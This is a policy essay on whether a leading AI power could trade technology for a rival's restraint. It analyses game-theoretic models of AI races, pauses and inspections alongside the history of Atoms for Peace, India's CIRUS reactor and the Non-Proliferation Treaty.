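The parity argument depends on diminishing returns, which AI may not have. A country that could already deliver 400 warheads gained almost nothing from the next 400. But nobody knows of a level of AI capability beyond which more stops being useful, and if AI systems speed up research on their successors, a small lead could grow. Two evenly matched AI rivals might therefore have strong reasons to keep racing, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. However, if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, the leader won't be able to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival, and the size of the gap matters less than either side fears.

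Nuclear deterrence also works by making a deliberate attack suicidal. A warhead can protect a government for 40 years without being used, but AI systems are worth having only if somebody uses them, so developers run some risk every day. The threat of retaliation does nothing to stop a company from losing control of its own model. For that danger, the record of nuclear accidents is a better guide than the data on crises, and it gives parity little support. Soviet parity meant a second large arsenal, with its own crews and faulty warning system. Helping an AI laggard reach the frontier would likewise create a second place where a dangerous system could fail. The comparison is least favourable to sharing if the laggard is careless with the new system, and less worrying if it was already building something nearly as dangerous with poorer methods.

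Some of the nuclear record does seem to apply to AI, because it concerns how governments respond to being behind rather than what warheads can do. The Soviet Union took its greatest risk when it was far behind and everyone knew it, and it refused limits that would have kept it behind. If China reasons the same way, it is unlikely to accept a freeze on AI that preserves a large American lead, which is Friedman's objection to the AI Futures plan. The American debate of 1945 to 1954 suggests that the leading country may also be dangerous, because it may be tempted to strike while it still can. A government that chose to share its technology would presumably be less tempted, but a later government might regret that choice.

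None of this tests the effect of sharing. The Soviet Union reached parity through its own effort, with help from spies who probably saved it a year or two on the first bomb. It had shown it could keep up without American help, so the United States couldn't take parity away by ending an agreement, and both governments bargained with that in mind. A laggard that had caught up on borrowed technology would be in a weaker position, and might owe something in return. The two superpowers never tried sharing strategic weapons technology with each other. President Reagan offered in the 1980s to share missile defences, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, didn't believe him.

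## Can a leader buy restraint with technology?

A leader that shares technology can ask the laggard to stop racing in return. Stafford and Trager model this trade in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from July 2022. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its case study is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and gained a claim to help with civilian nuclear energy. In the AI version, the laggard stops its own research and leaves the decisive breakthrough to the leader. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the laggard keeps improving but never gets closer to the leader.

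### The terms of the deal

In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and sometimes produces a discovery. A discovery brings everyday benefits in every later period. The states split these benefits equally if both have the discovery, and the leader gets them all if only the leader has it. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

Any discovery that advances the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser is harmed. In this model, a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can win, whereas in the race model that Stafford and Trager wrote with Dafoe, it can win with a weaker technology.

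Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead. Each time it makes another, it gives the laggard the oldest one the laggard lacks, and the gap returns to two. The leader keeps transformative AI for itself. If the leader withholds any other discovery, or the laggard does any research, both sides start racing and never return to the deal.

The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing its own research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is doing research and the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tried out.

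### When a distant laggard drops out

Whether the leader has to offer anything depends partly on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. In the paper's main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery each period, and its accidents reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. Both states discount the future by 5% per period, so a benefit of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today.

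Let α be the everyday benefit per period of one discovery. A laggard with no hope of winning still gets α/2 per period from each discovery it makes itself. A period of research therefore brings it 0.4 × 19 × α/2, or 3.8α, in benefits and 1.25 in losses, including harm from its own accidents. If α is below about 0.33, the losses exceed the benefits and a distant laggard drops out without any deal.

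By the same rules, if α is between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would keep researching, but the leader would share its discoveries however far ahead it was, to avoid the laggard's accidents. Above 0.5, a leader that is far enough ahead prefers to keep its discoveries and accept the accidents. In general, if everyday gains are small enough, a laggard that is far enough behind doesn't race, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect.

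### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

With larger everyday gains, a deal may work only at a medium-sized gap, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their example, α is 0.9 and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The paper's chart shows who keeps the deal at each gap. The amounts and probabilities below come from working through the paper's rules with the same settings.

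| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader defects |

The leader's figures apply just after a new discovery, when it decides whether to share. Withholding the discovery brings the leader an extra 0.45 in every later period, worth 9 in total, but it also restarts the race. A leader that was two ahead would then be three ahead with a 17% chance of losing, so it shares. A leader that was three ahead would be four ahead with a 12% chance of losing, and it accepts that risk and withholds.

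If the harm from losing is only 1, no deal is possible, because the leader does better by withholding its technology at every gap. The laggard would accept a deal even at a gap of 1, where it gains 2.5.

Higher stakes help because they make the leader more afraid of a race. They also make the laggard keener to race, but a laggard that is far enough behind will always take the deal, since its chance of winning shrinks towards zero. The leader's fear has to be strong enough to keep it sharing out to that distance. Applying the paper's rules to other costs of losing gives this pattern:

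| Cost of losing, per period | Gaps at which both keep the deal |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 or 4 |

Because gaps come in whole units, some intermediate costs, such as 2.5, allow no deal. Stafford and Trager suspect that the cases where a gap of 1 is small enough for the leader and large enough for the laggard are also an artefact of using whole units. Still, the workable gap widens as the stakes rise. If both governments came to fear an AI race more, the United States might need a larger lead before China would accept such a deal.

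This result is unusual because in most models of AI races, lower stakes make the race safer. The paper assumes losing is equally bad for both states, which hides an important difference between them. If the harm from losing is 4 for the leader and 1 for the laggard, the deal works at gaps of 1 and 2. A bargain therefore works best when the leader fears losing and the laggard doesn't, so reassuring the laggard helps but reassuring the leader does harm.

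### Do nuclear bargains follow this pattern?

Two studies of nuclear bargaining give different answers. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, also finds a Goldilocks zone. He studied states that used the possibility of building a bomb to win concessions from the United States, as Japan did when it bargained for the return of Okinawa. He argues that a state's position is strongest when it first becomes able to produce the material for a bomb. Before that its threat is weak, and afterwards others find it harder to believe that it will stop. This makes a more advanced state a bad partner for a different reason than in Stafford and Trager's model, where a close laggard is a bad partner because it might win.

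Bas and Coe reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They find that deals are most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or close to success, and least likely in between. The historical record of such deals supports their predictions. Unlike Stafford and Trager, they include the possibility of war in their theory. A state close to success can make a credible deal because its rivals would attack if it broke the deal. Late deals are also more generous, so a state that expects one has a reason to refuse an early offer and continue its programme.

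In the model, any research by the laggard ends the sharing bargain and starts a permanent race, so the laggard can't do some research and then come back for better terms. A real laggard might expect to be forgiven. At a gap of 2 in the worked example, both sides gain from the bargain, so if the laggard did research for one period and found nothing, both would be better off resuming it. A laggard that foresaw this would have less reason to keep to the bargain.

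### Why technology can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments give the laggard a reason to keep its promise, but the leader keeps all its discoveries, so the gap between them grows.

Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead and pays the laggard every period. After eight more discoveries it is ten ahead, and under the example's rules the laggard's chance of winning a race has fallen from 24% to about 1%. The leader then has little reason to keep paying. If a laggard that far behind wouldn't race even without payment, the leader can stop without consequences. A laggard that expects this will start racing while its threat still matters. The leader expects that in turn, so it would stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning applies to each earlier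 period, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard as close, and therefore as threatening, as when the deal began.

Stafford and Trager find cases where a leader can buy restraint with either money or technology, and cases where only money works. If discoveries are rare, the gap grows so slowly that the laggard can count on many years of payments. Sharing technology works better than paying when everyday discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

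Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, is more optimistic about concessions. In his model of nuclear bargaining, they last because the state receiving them would start building a bomb if they stopped. That only works while the state can still build one. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk, one reason states build bombs despite the offers available is that they expect to lose the ability to do so. So concessions of any kind should last if they leave the receiver able to do what it agreed not to do. A country that agreed not to enrich uranium could keep its engineers and its ore, but an AI laggard that agreed not to do research would fall further behind every month.

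Whether a leader can buy restraint with AI depends a lot on what it offers. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access to AI systems, and profits. Sharing profits is just giving money, and access through an interface may not be much better at buying restraint, because a laggard that can only query the leader's model doesn't learn how to build one. If the leader cut off access after five years, the laggard could be five years further behind, unless it had used the access to train its own models.

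### What happens when one side can cheat in secret

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions and check numerically whether the deal still holds.

In one scenario, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't use its discoveries on a large scale without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the research. If the research fails, the laggard still receives the leader's technology and so never falls further behind. Under some conditions, the laggard would therefore always cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never shares anything. But a deal to share technology in exchange for restraint can survive without inspections if transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely or harmful, because secret research then isn't worthwhile.

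In the other extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't tell when the leader owes it one. The leader has to hand over one discovery at regular intervals. This can work too, but the gap between them depends on luck. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead and has to share one every three periods. There is a 1% chance that it will discover nothing in the first nine periods. If that happened, it would have given away its whole lead by the sixth period and have nothing to hand over in the ninth. The laggard couldn't tell whether the leader had been unlucky or was cheating, and the deal would collapse.

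Each extension leaves only one side uninformed. Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader can hide progress only if it doesn't make money from it, which would limit its incentive to cheat. This is less reassuring for AI, because a company can profit from an unreleased model by using it to speed up its own research. Stafford and Trager think hidden progress would do the laggard little harm, since it has already conceded transformative AI to the leader. But the laggard also relies on staying close enough to threaten a race, and hidden progress would weaken that threat.

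### What the model leaves out

The leader's gain from the deal depends heavily on the assumption that shared technology is safe for the receiver. Stafford and Trager defend this assumption by arguing that the leader has already made the mistakes and can pass on its operating methods and rules along with its designs. But a laggard could remove a model's safeguards or connect it to systems the leader never tested. In the example, each discovery the laggard makes itself causes about 0.63 units of accident harm to each side. If a discovery it receives causes more than roughly a quarter of that harm, the leader no longer gains from the deal at a gap of 2.

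The model also leaves out spending on safety. In it, a state that does research has the same chance of an accident however careful it is, and transformative AI carries no risk of its own. The deal therefore makes the race safer only by getting one state to stop its research. At a gap of 2, it nearly halves the expected number of accidents but delays transformative AI by only about 6%. If most of the danger comes from the final system, that delay would do little good by itself. Stafford and Trager suggest in a footnote that a state without a competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners. This is plausible, and Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a reason to believe it, but a leader might also use its secure position to go faster, as the Manhattan Project did.

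The hardest condition for a rival state to accept may be that the leader always wins. In the example, a laggard two discoveries behind gives up a 24% chance of victory in exchange for everyday technology and lower research costs. That trade makes sense if the loss from defeat is 4 per period, but not if it is more than about 5.8. The model includes no other reason to refuse, such as pride or a duty to future citizens. In 1964, the Soviet Union refused to freeze its missile forces at an inferior level, even though a freeze wouldn't have guaranteed the United States anything like a final victory. A government that expected transformative AI to leave it permanently at a foreign power's mercy would probably want more than older software in return for giving up its chance of winning.

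### What if a deal narrows the gap?

The bargain keeps the gap constant, so it provides little support for sharing that would close the gap. If the leader in the example shared enough extra technology to reduce the gap from 2 to 1, the laggard's chance of winning would rise from 24% to 35%, and it would abandon the deal and resume racing.

Giving the laggard some technology could help if the gap is slightly too large for a deal to last. A leader that is three discoveries ahead won't keep a deal at that gap, but it does better by giving away one discovery and then keeping a deal at a gap of two than by racing. The laggard also gains. At a gap of four, the leader would have to give away two discoveries, and by the same calculation it would rather race. Stafford and Trager consider only deals that preserve the original gap, but their rules imply that a small one-time transfer can make a lasting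 deal possible. Governments would find it hard to use this result because nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries correspond to a lead of six to nine months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the same question through a deal that transfers no capabilities. Two countries pause their AI progress, and inspectors look for secret work. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a paused leader, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

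Inspections have to deter cheating without costing more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the average payoff from cheating to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). The faster a country can cheat successfully, the more intensive inspections must be to reach that 32%. At their assumed cost, inspections are worthwhile to the countries only if cheating takes at least 6.9 months to succeed.

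The time the follower would need to catch up in secret shrinks even if both sides comply with the pause, because their stocks of chips keep growing and more chips would make a secret project faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, so the pause is sustainable only until about month 19. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 32, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

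More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond:

| Position at the start of the pause | Time a cheat needs at the start | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of progress from the leader's ideas | 12 months | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from the leader's ideas | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, none from the leader's ideas | 6 months | Never holds |
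| Follower six months behind, as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, a six-month lead is decisive | 6 months | Never holds |

Gan doesn't study a leader that gives capabilities away, but the paper's simplified formula shows what could happen. If G is the gap, a the follower's own rate of progress, and δ the share of the gap that the spread of ideas closes each month, the follower needs ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months to catch a paused leader. With inputs that give a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, halving the gap cuts the catch-up time to about eight months, which would still leave room for an agreement, but only for a short time.

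Sharing technology that improved the follower's prospects in a race could make it a more reliable partner in a pause. Gan varies how much control each country would expect if the pause failed and both raced. With an even split, the pause can hold until month 19. If the leader expected 60% of the control, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the limit would fall to month 3. If the leader expected 45%, the limit would rise to month 26. But sharing the technology would also shorten the leader's time to respond, and which effect is stronger would depend on the transfer.

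These dates depend on invented values and on judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win for the follower, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

A deal that relies on the threat of a race can also fail if a race is too dangerous for the threat to be credible. The main example assumes that a race would be less dangerous than Gan's simulation suggests. With the simulation's 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, so no amount of inspection could deter cheating. Racing would become safe enough for the threat to work only after six months of safety research during the pause, and by month 10 time would have run out. Stafford and Trager's deal could fail in the same way if both states feared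 a race enough, because its only punishment is a race.

### Deals in which nobody wins the race

Some newer proposals ask both sides to give up the decisive technology, at least for a while. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting countries keep access to current AI applications. The laggard would no longer have to accept defeat, which is its strongest reason to refuse. But the leader would lose the guaranteed victory that persuades it to share in Stafford and Trager's model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from restraint for its own sake. That may be true if the danger is great enough, but an American government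 would have to believe it before agreeing to restraint on those grounds.

The AI Futures plan combines open publication of training methods with a pause from 2035 to 2040, with AI at the level of top human experts. In Gan's analysis, this is a very long pause between countries that would by then be quite similar. To succeed, the plan would need either much cheaper inspections than in the main example or a threat to destroy computing power that is more credible than a threat to race.

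*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using chips as the reward, by barring countries without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing them. Chips suit a conditional deal better than knowledge does, but they also let the receiver achieve more through its own research. In Gan's model, a follower with more computing power catches a paused leader sooner.

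All these deals require more openness than the rivals now allow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies states' willingness to accept the necessary monitoring as a key uncertainty. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that they start by exchanging information about the locations of major data centres and the capabilities of unreleased systems. This would give the laggard no new technology, and it would help both governments judge whether either would keep a bargain given the gap between them. But the laggard might also learn that it was close enough to win.

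## Did Atoms for Peace buy restraint?

The largest attempt to share nuclear technology with conditions attached began on 8 December 1953 with a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity. The American programme named after the speech gave reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, most of which had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, the rival that the speech was mainly about, received almost nothing. The programme therefore provides a good deal of evidence on whether conditions change a receiver's conduct, but much less on what happens when the leader in a race shares with its competitor.

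### What Eisenhower offered

Eisenhower wanted the restraint to come from the nuclear powers, which would have less material left for bombs after contributing some of it. He didn't ask the receiving countries to give up anything. He argued that secrecy would fail anyway, because other nations, "possibly all others", would eventually have the knowledge that only a few had then. The first contributions would be small, but countries could make them without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system. He said the Soviet Union had to be one of the contributors.

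The pool wouldn't have narrowed the American lead. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Soviet leaders had their own doubts. In 1954 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that reactors built for electricity would also produce material for bombs. He was right. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a chemical process called reprocessing can extract the plutonium for use in a weapon. (The other way to get bomb material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that fissions easily. Light enrichment makes reactor fuel and heavy enrichment makes bomb material.)

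The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a founding member, but it never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, and countries that wanted fuel mostly preferred to deal directly with a supplier. The plan did not slow the arms race either. The United States had somewhat more than a thousand warheads when Eisenhower spoke and about 31,000 in 1967.

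### Promises about reactors, not countries

Since 1946, American law had forbidden the government to share nuclear know-how even with Britain, its wartime partner. In August 1954 Congress allowed civilian cooperation with any country that signed an agreement and promised not to use what it received for weapons. Turkey signed the first such agreement in June 1955, and dozens of countries followed within a few years. The United States offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. Scientists use these small reactors for training, experiments and making medical isotopes, not for generating electricity. At first the United States supplied fuel enriched to no more than 20%, but it later sent many countries fuel enriched to about 90%, which is good enough for a bomb.

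The promise covered the equipment and material a country received, but not its other activities. A government could use an American reactor only for peaceful purposes and build another for weapons, using engineers trained on the first. Israel did something close to this. It ran an American research reactor under inspection at Nahal Soreq while it secretly built a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona with French help. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), American intelligence didn't learn of the weapons programme until a few years after it began, and then tended to underestimate its progress.

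At first, any inspectors came from the supplying country. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, for small research reactors, and later extended them to larger plants. The method is essentially an audit. The operator keeps accounts of all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count and measure. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock, and inspectors have to explain any shortfall. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

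Accounting for nuclear material works well when the material comes in countable pieces. A missing fuel rod at a research reactor is easy to notice, but a large reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solution, which has to be measured. If the plant separates 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a first bomb with 8 kg.

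Safeguards are meant to reveal a theft of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react, but they can't physically prevent it. Until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost entirely at sites that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, yet Miller reports that it acquired enrichment technology largely undetected after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the programme. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992, by which time it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

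### India and the CIRUS reactor

Canada offered India a 40-megawatt research reactor in 1955, and the two governments signed the agreement the next year. The United States supplied about 20 tonnes of heavy water, which the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. The agreements predated the IAEA, and neither supplier secured a right to inspect.

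The design of CIRUS made the promise harder to enforce. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself, so Canada couldn't shut it down by withholding fuel. India also completed its own reprocessing plant in 1964, using a method the United States had made public in the 1950s. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities over the two decades before India's first nuclear test.

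In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used plutonium from Canadian-supplied reactors in an explosion. She didn't accept his reading of the agreement. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was already in use, and the United States had spent years studying such explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours. India would have had less room to argue if the agreement had banned all explosions rather than only non-peaceful purposes.

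Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days and ended it in 1976. This delayed India's nuclear program and made it more expensive, but India already had the trained staff, the reprocessing plant and the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010.

India's test had more effect on the rules for other countries. The main suppliers began to meet in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which called for IAEA safeguards on exports. In 1978 the United States went further and made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer country's nuclear facilities, including those the country had built itself. The rest of the group adopted that condition in 1992, 18 years after the test, so a country could no longer buy from the main suppliers while running a reactor without inspection.

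The suppliers eventually stopped holding India itself to this rule. Miller notes that the United States imposed sanctions on India in the late 1970s and then waived them because it had other priorities. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India altogether, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and had no intention of giving up its arsenal. A government considering breaking a supply condition could reasonably conclude that the penalty will end if its country is important enough.

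### Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden

Canada also sold Taiwan a research reactor that was very similar to CIRUS and started up in 1973. Taiwan was pursuing nuclear weapons too, but it was in a much weaker position than India. It imported over 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and planned to replace much of that with nuclear power stations running on enriched uranium from the United States. Miller cites an account of a 1977 meeting where Taiwanese officials discussed American demands over their nuclear programme. Most said that Taiwan had to accept the demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

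South Korea faced a similar choice. The United States threatened to cut off its nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors, unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both Taiwan and South Korea ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. But Miller notes that they also feared losing American military protection and foreign aid, so the threats to their civilian nuclear programmes might not have been enough on their own.

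Taiwan's restraint didn't last, either. In the 1980s it secretly resumed weapons-related work. The United States found out because Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was working for the CIA. After he defected in January 1988, the United States had the Canadian reactor shut down. The conditions held only because the United States was still supplying Taiwan and spying on it more than ten years after the first confrontation.

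In Sweden, dependence on American supplies helped discourage a weapons programme without an open threat. Sweden's nuclear energy programme, which began in the late 1940s, was also meant to provide plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had also worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. Switching to them meant buying American fuel, accepting American inspections and getting plutonium less suited to bombs. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to steer countries towards such reactors. Miller considers the resulting dependence a significant reason why Sweden never built a bomb, but not the only one.

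These are friendly cases, as Miller acknowledges, since all three countries relied on the United States or had good relations with it. Less friendly cases went differently. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that produced uranium for bombs. It faced sanctions from the mid-1970s, but its leaders believed these were partly about apartheid and would continue even if they stopped the weapons programme, so stopping would have gained them little. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor before the 1979 revolution. In an account published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes how Iran secretly used fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor for plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992. By then the United States had long since ended cooperation, so it had no nuclear help left to withdraw.

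### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty a bargain?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, a promise Atoms for Peace had not required. They also agreed to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

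Stafford and Trager see civilian help in exchange for restraint as the treaty's central bargain. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase within a decade. They grant that American alliances also held the number down, but say civilian aid seems to have mattered in Egypt and Ukraine.

Egypt and Ukraine are both plausible examples of nuclear sharing encouraging restraint, but neither case is simple. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 largely because it wanted to buy power reactors, but it didn't start building its first one until 2022. Ukraine inherited power reactors and Soviet warheads in 1991, and a 1994 deal gave it reactor fuel in return for the warheads. But it also received money and security assurances, and it had never had full control of the weapons, so nobody can tell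 how much the fuel contributed to its decision to give them up.

Some historians doubt that the treaty traded technology for restraint, and the order of events supports them. The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, contained no promise of civilian help. The duty to share was added later, after countries such as Mexico pressed for it. The superpowers wanted the treaty because they didn't want more nuclear rivals, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. Many members didn't want a bomb, so they gave up little by signing, and others cared more about whether their neighbours would sign than about civilian help.

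Countries could also receive nuclear aid without joining the treaty, so the aid wasn't reserved for those that had made its promise. Until 1978 the United States could supply a country outside the treaty as long as that country accepted inspections at the facilities being supplied, and most other suppliers could do so until 1992. India, which never joined, kept receiving American fuel for its Tarapur power station for several years after its nuclear test.

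Still, the late addition of Article IV shows that some countries wanted the promise of help enough to insist on it. Using case studies of how governments decided, Gibbons (2019) finds in *Supply to Deny* that nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade states to join the treaty and related agreements, and that joining gives a state more to lose if it later decides to build weapons. So the aid probably helped bring in some hesitant members, even if it wasn't why the superpowers wrote the treaty or why most countries signed.

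### Did aid spread the bomb?

Civilian nuclear aid could lead to weapons in three ways. It trains people and provides equipment that a weapons programme would need, creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may later lobby for a bomb, and gives a government an innocent reason to buy suspicious technology. Miller argues, however, that a nuclear energy programme attracts foreign spies and inspectors and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

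*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) looked at a narrower set of transfers, namely enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs, and found that they were an important determinant of which countries got nuclear weapons. That result is expected, since a bomb requires either enrichment or reprocessing. Miller also cites a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which linked weapons programmes to the IAEA's own technical aid for producing and processing nuclear fuel.

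Kroenig and three other scholars responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Any study of this kind has to deal with selection, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian aid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and that half of those 10, and no others, will start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. Eight of the 10 sign a civilian agreement, compared with 30 of the other 90. On average, four of the 38 countries with agreements then start a programme (10.5%), compared with one of the 62 without (1.6%). Aid seems to make a weapons programme more than six times as likely, though in this example it has no effect.

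Suppliers also choose whom to help. In separate work on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries give nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Allies and enemies of enemies are often in dangerous regions, so they may have wanted weapons even without the aid, which would make aid look more dangerous than it is. If suppliers refuse to help countries they suspect of wanting weapons, that would have the opposite effect.

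Miller's data cover 1954 to 2000 and record whether a country had a nuclear power station, not whether it received aid. The table gives his main comparisons, unadjusted for other differences between countries.

| | No power reactor | Power reactor running or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
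| US intelligence reports that underestimated a programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence reports that overestimated a programme | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of a weapons programme with US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

(The intelligence and sanctions figures include some earlier years, and the count of completed programmes runs up to 2017.) The first row's unfavourable result for nuclear energy is based on only four decisions to start a weapons programme, or 0.51% of 780 yearly observations. The difference is only marginally significant, and in a related model it loses even that significance if Iran is left out.

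After adjusting for wealth and industry, Miller estimates that a country with a power reactor has about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. At the rates in the table, that would raise the chance of starting one over 40 years from about 8% to 11%. The estimate isn't statistically significant, and in seven of his nine models the odds are lower with a reactor. Having a basic industrial capacity, by contrast, multiplies the odds by about seven. Because the data include so few weapons programmes, Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect of reactors in either direction.

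The intelligence figures support Miller's claim that a nuclear energy programme is poor cover for a bomb, but they don't show that it makes outsiders' assessments more accurate. American reports were right about a third of the time for countries with and without energy programmes. For countries with them, analysts mostly made fewer underestimates and more overestimates. Overestimating may deter a country that is thinking of cheating, but it could also lead to sanctions or even an attack on a country that is much further from a bomb than its enemies believe.

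Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power station, so Miller counts them as having no energy programme. Miller also deliberately leaves out research reactors, such as CIRUS, which were most of what Atoms for Peace gave away in its early years. Miller's results therefore suggest that inspected power stations running on imported fuel add little to the danger, but they don't show the same for research reactors, training or published methods. Such aid plainly made some countries, including India, more capable of building a bomb, and it may have made a few countries more willing to build one.

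### What happened to the givers

Sharing changed how the United States treated other countries' nuclear programmes more than it changed the US programme. Besides the rules on exports, the United States intervened in the 1970s against sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and at least partly succeeded in each case, according to Miller. In 2004 President Bush proposed that the main suppliers stop selling such technology to any country that didn't already have it (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The proposal failed, and the Obama administration instead tried to write restrictions into some of its individual agreements.

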